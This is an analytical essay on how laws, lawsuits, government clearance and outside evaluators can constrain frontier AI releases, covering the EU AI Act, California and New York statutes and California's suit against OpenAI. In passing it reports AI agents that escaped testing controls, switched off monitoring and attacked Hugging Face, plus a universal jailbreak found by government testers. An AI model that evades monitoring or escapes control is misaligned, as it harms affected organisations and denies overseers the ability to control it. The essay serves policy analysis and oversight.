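| Instrument | Power over a release | Who can discover a breach | What follows |
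|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Signatories may not release a model whose risk they find unacceptable; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | None; developers must publish and follow their own rules | The state, mainly through developers' reports and employees | Up to $1 million per violation |
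| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None; the approach is the same as California's | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | A judge could order a company to change its practices | The attorney general, by subpoena | Court orders, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |
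| White House Accord | None | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | None | The evaluators, within the access OpenAI agrees to | A published report, possibly with redactions |

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers over a release. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

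Under the Code of Practice, these duties lead to a decision about each model. A developer that signs the code has to write down how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable, using a safety margin for errors and measurable tiers based on what a model can do. As in a good stop-ship criterion, the default is refusal, and the developer may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to reduce the risk, for example with more safeguards, and reassess it before proceeding. Where necessary, it has to restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it.

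But the developer makes this judgement itself and doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model. In the invented case, the company could set its tiers so that one successful attempt in ten counts as acceptable, explain why in its model report, and launch on the 15th. The Commission might find the explanation unconvincing, but customers would probably be using the model by then.

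Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on such a disagreement. Its AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. A panel of scientists can alert the office to a risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about the developer. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

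The fines are large enough to influence a company's decision to launch. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 15 times the $40 million that the delay would cost in the invented case. A company that cared only about money would still launch if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was below one in 15. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so developers have little experience to help them estimate that chance.

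Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on unacceptable risk. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a purely internal research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

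### State laws that enforce a developer's own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must set their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, publish them in a framework, and follow them. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

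A published safety rule can therefore become a legal duty. If the company in the invented case had put its one-in-a-hundred limit in its framework and launched on the 15th anyway, California's attorney general could sue for a penalty. If the framework let the chief executive waive the limit, a launch under that clause would probably be lawful. The company could also loosen the limit before launching. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and its reasons, so outsiders may learn of the change only after the release.

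California depends heavily on developers and their employees to tell it about breaches. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger or a violation, and the company may not punish them for it. Jenner & Block reported in November 2025 that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help, because a lawyer who receives test logs may not notice that the important test is missing.

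The penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. In the hypothetical case, the maximum fine for one violation is a fortieth of the cost of the delay, so the company would save money by launching even if it were certain to pay that fine. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. It barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with legislators, who passed them in 2026. The changes removed the ban, rewrote most of the act along the lines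 of California's SB 53, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. However, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California's usual deadline.

"Unreasonable" is as open to argument as "sufficient", so the original ban might have led to years of litigation, but a judge would have made the final decision on what the word meant. Even a developer that had published no limit would have had to defend its decision to release. Under the final version, a developer mainly has to show that it followed its own document.

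Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can request records that no employee has thought to report and can notice that a required test never took place, which addresses the weakest part of the other state laws. How much an audit can enforce still depends on the framework the auditor checks the records against, because a company can easily pass if that framework requires very little.

### California's suit against OpenAI

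When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in November 2026, it relied on laws much older than SB 53. Its first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK explains.

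The claim of misleading conduct depends on what OpenAI told the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, so a company could face the same claim even if it had published no safety policy.

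Bonta must also answer the defence that nobody could have expected the attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. CBS News reports that he also cited nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

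OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour. It had published its own technical report and an independent one, told affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These steps could persuade a judge to issue fewer new orders against OpenAI, but they don't settle whether it broke the law before July.

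The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for every person who received a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, but these would be hard to calculate for an internal test that earned nothing directly.

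A court order would matter more than the penalties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and a company that disobeys such an order risks contempt of court. The order could impose conditions on testing and training that OpenAI couldn't waive or rewrite. But the state filed its suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. The suit also concerns how OpenAI develops and tests models, so even a victory might not give the state control over an ordinary launch. California and Delaware have more direct power over releases through the 2025 restructuring commitments, which Not For Private Gain argues also cover the decisions behind the incident.

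Bonta has also struggled to get information from OpenAI. In the complaint, quoted by The Vanguard USA from CyberScoop, his office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, and hasn't answered detailed questions about the 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so. If the complaint is accurate, Bonta learned little that OpenAI hadn't chosen to release, even though he had subpoena power and the incident was well publicised.

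Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited both the company's October disclosure about agents that could switch off monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Compulsory incident reports reduce this problem because staying silent about an incident would also break the law.

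California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI-related investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a state that depends on a few companies for much of its tax revenue may find it hard to stop them from releasing their main products.

### Who cleared GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called it the first American frontier model to be cleared for release through a government access process. No law required OpenAI to obtain this clearance.

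President Donald Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in early June. Under it, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, and participation is voluntary, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Late that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

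The Commerce Department reportedly approved the broad rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* says that Axios attributed this to one person familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* adds that officials were deciding on each model separately, without a fixed approval framework. OpenAI therefore had no published standard to meet, and outsiders can't tell what result would have led to a refusal.

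OpenAI said that it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but that complying was the best way to get the model to the public soon. The request was voluntary but difficult to refuse, because on 12 June the same department had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. OpenAI could see what officials might do to a company that released a model against their wishes.

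The request delayed the general release by a couple of weeks, which no state law has done. But the same officials could ask for nothing next time, or clear a model for political reasons, without breaking any rule. A developer that wanted a weak review would need to persuade only a few people, and the public might never learn what the officials had tested.

### The White House Accord and outside reviews

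On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the voluntary accord has no legal force. A company that broke it would risk the president's anger and some bad publicity. In November, OpenAI said its new agreements with four outside evaluators supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may have had some effect even without penalties, although Altman had promised outside evaluators more than two weeks before he signed it.

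Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers read a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. When the company introduced the rule in February 2026, it said its models didn't yet require such a review, but it was already running trial reviews. Reviewers can reject an argument in public, as METR's criticism of the section on automated research shows, but Anthropic doesn't have to change its rating or withdraw a model in response.

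The Long-Term Benefit Trust makes these reviews harder for Anthropic to avoid. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request one, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. If Anthropic ignored a critical review, the trust could use its power to elect directors, but that would take months or years, too long to protect customers who use a model from launch day.

Other reviews also depend on an invitation. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed an OpenAI safety analysis, mostly agreed with it, and invited other developers to send similar documents. Four companies took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.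 Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge for themselves whether a deleted passage matters.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. The agreements are with Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; METR; Transluce, which studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The blogger thezvi considers the four organisations credible choices and quotes the agreements' terms at length.

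| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and earlier saved versions, training data, monitoring records and researchers; six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold material and choose whom Apollo interviews |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring results from that run | A narrower task than METR had proposed |
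| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents; six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Models' internal workings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research can now examine training data and several stages of the same model, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies. Most outside testers have had considerably less access. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether training rewarded it for deceiving its graders. Apollo argued in September that tests of a final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

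The publication terms also seem better than before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required evaluators to submit their work to OpenAI and get its written approval before publishing. METR (2025) described this process in its review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR did so without changing its conclusions. The reference was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer criteria for its capability thresholds. The removal may have been a fair use of confidentiality, but readers lost some evidence on a question that matters for enforcement.

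Apollo will publish two reports under the new terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for two days to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn that a monitor had been off.

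### Is this employee-level access?

The critics mainly complain that an employee can do many things these evaluators can't. thezvi notes that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that their projects are short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but other critics independently describe similar limits on access.

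These limits could keep evaluators from seeing the most important evidence. Before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed executives a warning about poor monitoring. An evaluator who can't read internal messages and can speak freely only to people on an approved list might never have learned of that warning, and it wouldn't appear in a model's training data or test results.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors bargain with the company for small improvements in access and asking his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three researchers are in dispute with OpenAI over their dismissal, but they worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report and know what outside investigators need.

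Mother Jones reports that two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit were first given two days on site for that investigation, and eventually had six days. They had too little time to analyse all the material themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people working for four months should do much better, though a large training run also produces far more records than anyone can read.

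OpenAI replies that there is no industry standard for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report. Some restrictions are easy to defend, since internal messages contain trade secrets and personal information, and a leak about a security weakness could help attackers. But OpenAI trusts thousands of employees with much of this material under confidentiality agreements, and Altman pledged to treat evaluators the same way.

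The scope of the work is a bigger problem for enforcement. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would include internal incidents, but OpenAI agreed to only one training run. Transluce may come closest to examining release decisions. It and OpenAI intend to begin an eight-week project in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform those decisions. For now, an evaluator could find that a model behaves well without learning whether anyone at OpenAI skipped a required review.

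Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calls the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. That seems fair, because they will produce evidence that nobody outside the company had before, although they don't fulfil what Altman promised.

### Can an evaluator delay a release?

None of these evaluators can delay a release on its own authority. Developers can wait for a result or release without one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still released the model on 5 February 2026.

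Government testers who work by voluntary agreement have no power to delay a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its arrangements with both governments' institutes as voluntary. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards on the model's dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version, and argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. If the institute had been able to delay the launch, it could have insisted on a second test.

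CAISI came closest to having binding sign-off with GPT-5.6, whose wider release waited while CAISI ran more tests. But the Commerce Department reportedly made the decision, and CAISI supplied the evidence. Similarly, the European Commission can appoint outside experts and use their findings to restrict a model.

An evaluator with a veto might be wrong, and would bear none of the losses from a delay. A developer might also stop inviting strict evaluators. A narrower right could meet Transformer's objection. The developer could agree not to launch until the evaluator had tested the final version, but still decide how to respond to the results. If the developer put this commitment in its published framework, California could enforce it under SB 53.

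### Why vague promises are safer to make

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives their lawyers a reason to ask for vaguer ones. Suppose two companies launch models whose filters each miss one attempt in ten. If one company has published a limit of one in a hundred and the other has promised "appropriate safeguards", the first has broken its framework, while the second can argue that it hasn't. OpenAI, for example, relied on an ambiguous clause to defend GPT-5.3-Codex.

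The word "may" can remove most of what an authority could enforce. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for European and Californian law, states that the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. OpenAI could assess a model only just before release without contradicting that sentence. A company can also keep its firmest promises outside the document it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework alongside the governance framework, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California. A court might have to decide which of a company's promises the law covers.

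Vague wording gives a company only limited protection. The EU's code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, so promising "appropriate safeguards" alone would not be enough. California can sue over misleading statements wherever a company makes them, and it can bring a nuisance claim even if the company promised nothing. But the code lets developers choose the tiers, and a nuisance case would take a long time to establish how safe a model should have been.

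A minimum standard would remove much of the advantage of being vague. If every developer had to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred attempts succeed, neither company could launch. The first company might still hesitate to promise a limit of one in a thousand, because it could then break its own rule while meeting the standard. A regulator could reduce that worry by not fining a company that misses its own stricter limit, provided it reports the miss promptly and still meets the minimum.

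Developers are trying to write common standards themselves. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work in several standards forums, now including one called Appia. OpenAI wants to turn what developers have learned into open practices that governments, companies and independent assessors can use in different countries. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, so a standard written without them could easily test the wrong things. But they would also have to follow the standard, and if every member has to agree to it, the least careful company can keep it weak.

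They could avoid some of this by starting from the best practices in existing frameworks, which SaferAI scores far above the typical company's, especially on governance. Every requirement in a standard built from those practices would already appear in at least one developer's framework. The standard would still have gaps where every framework is weak, such as in setting how much risk is tolerable, and governments would probably have to fill them.

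An industry standard also has no legal force until a law or a contract refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. American states could require published frameworks to meet a named standard, but they would need to update it often because a limit written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. If a good standard existed by 2028, auditors in Illinois could compare every developer with the same minimum, whatever each had promised.
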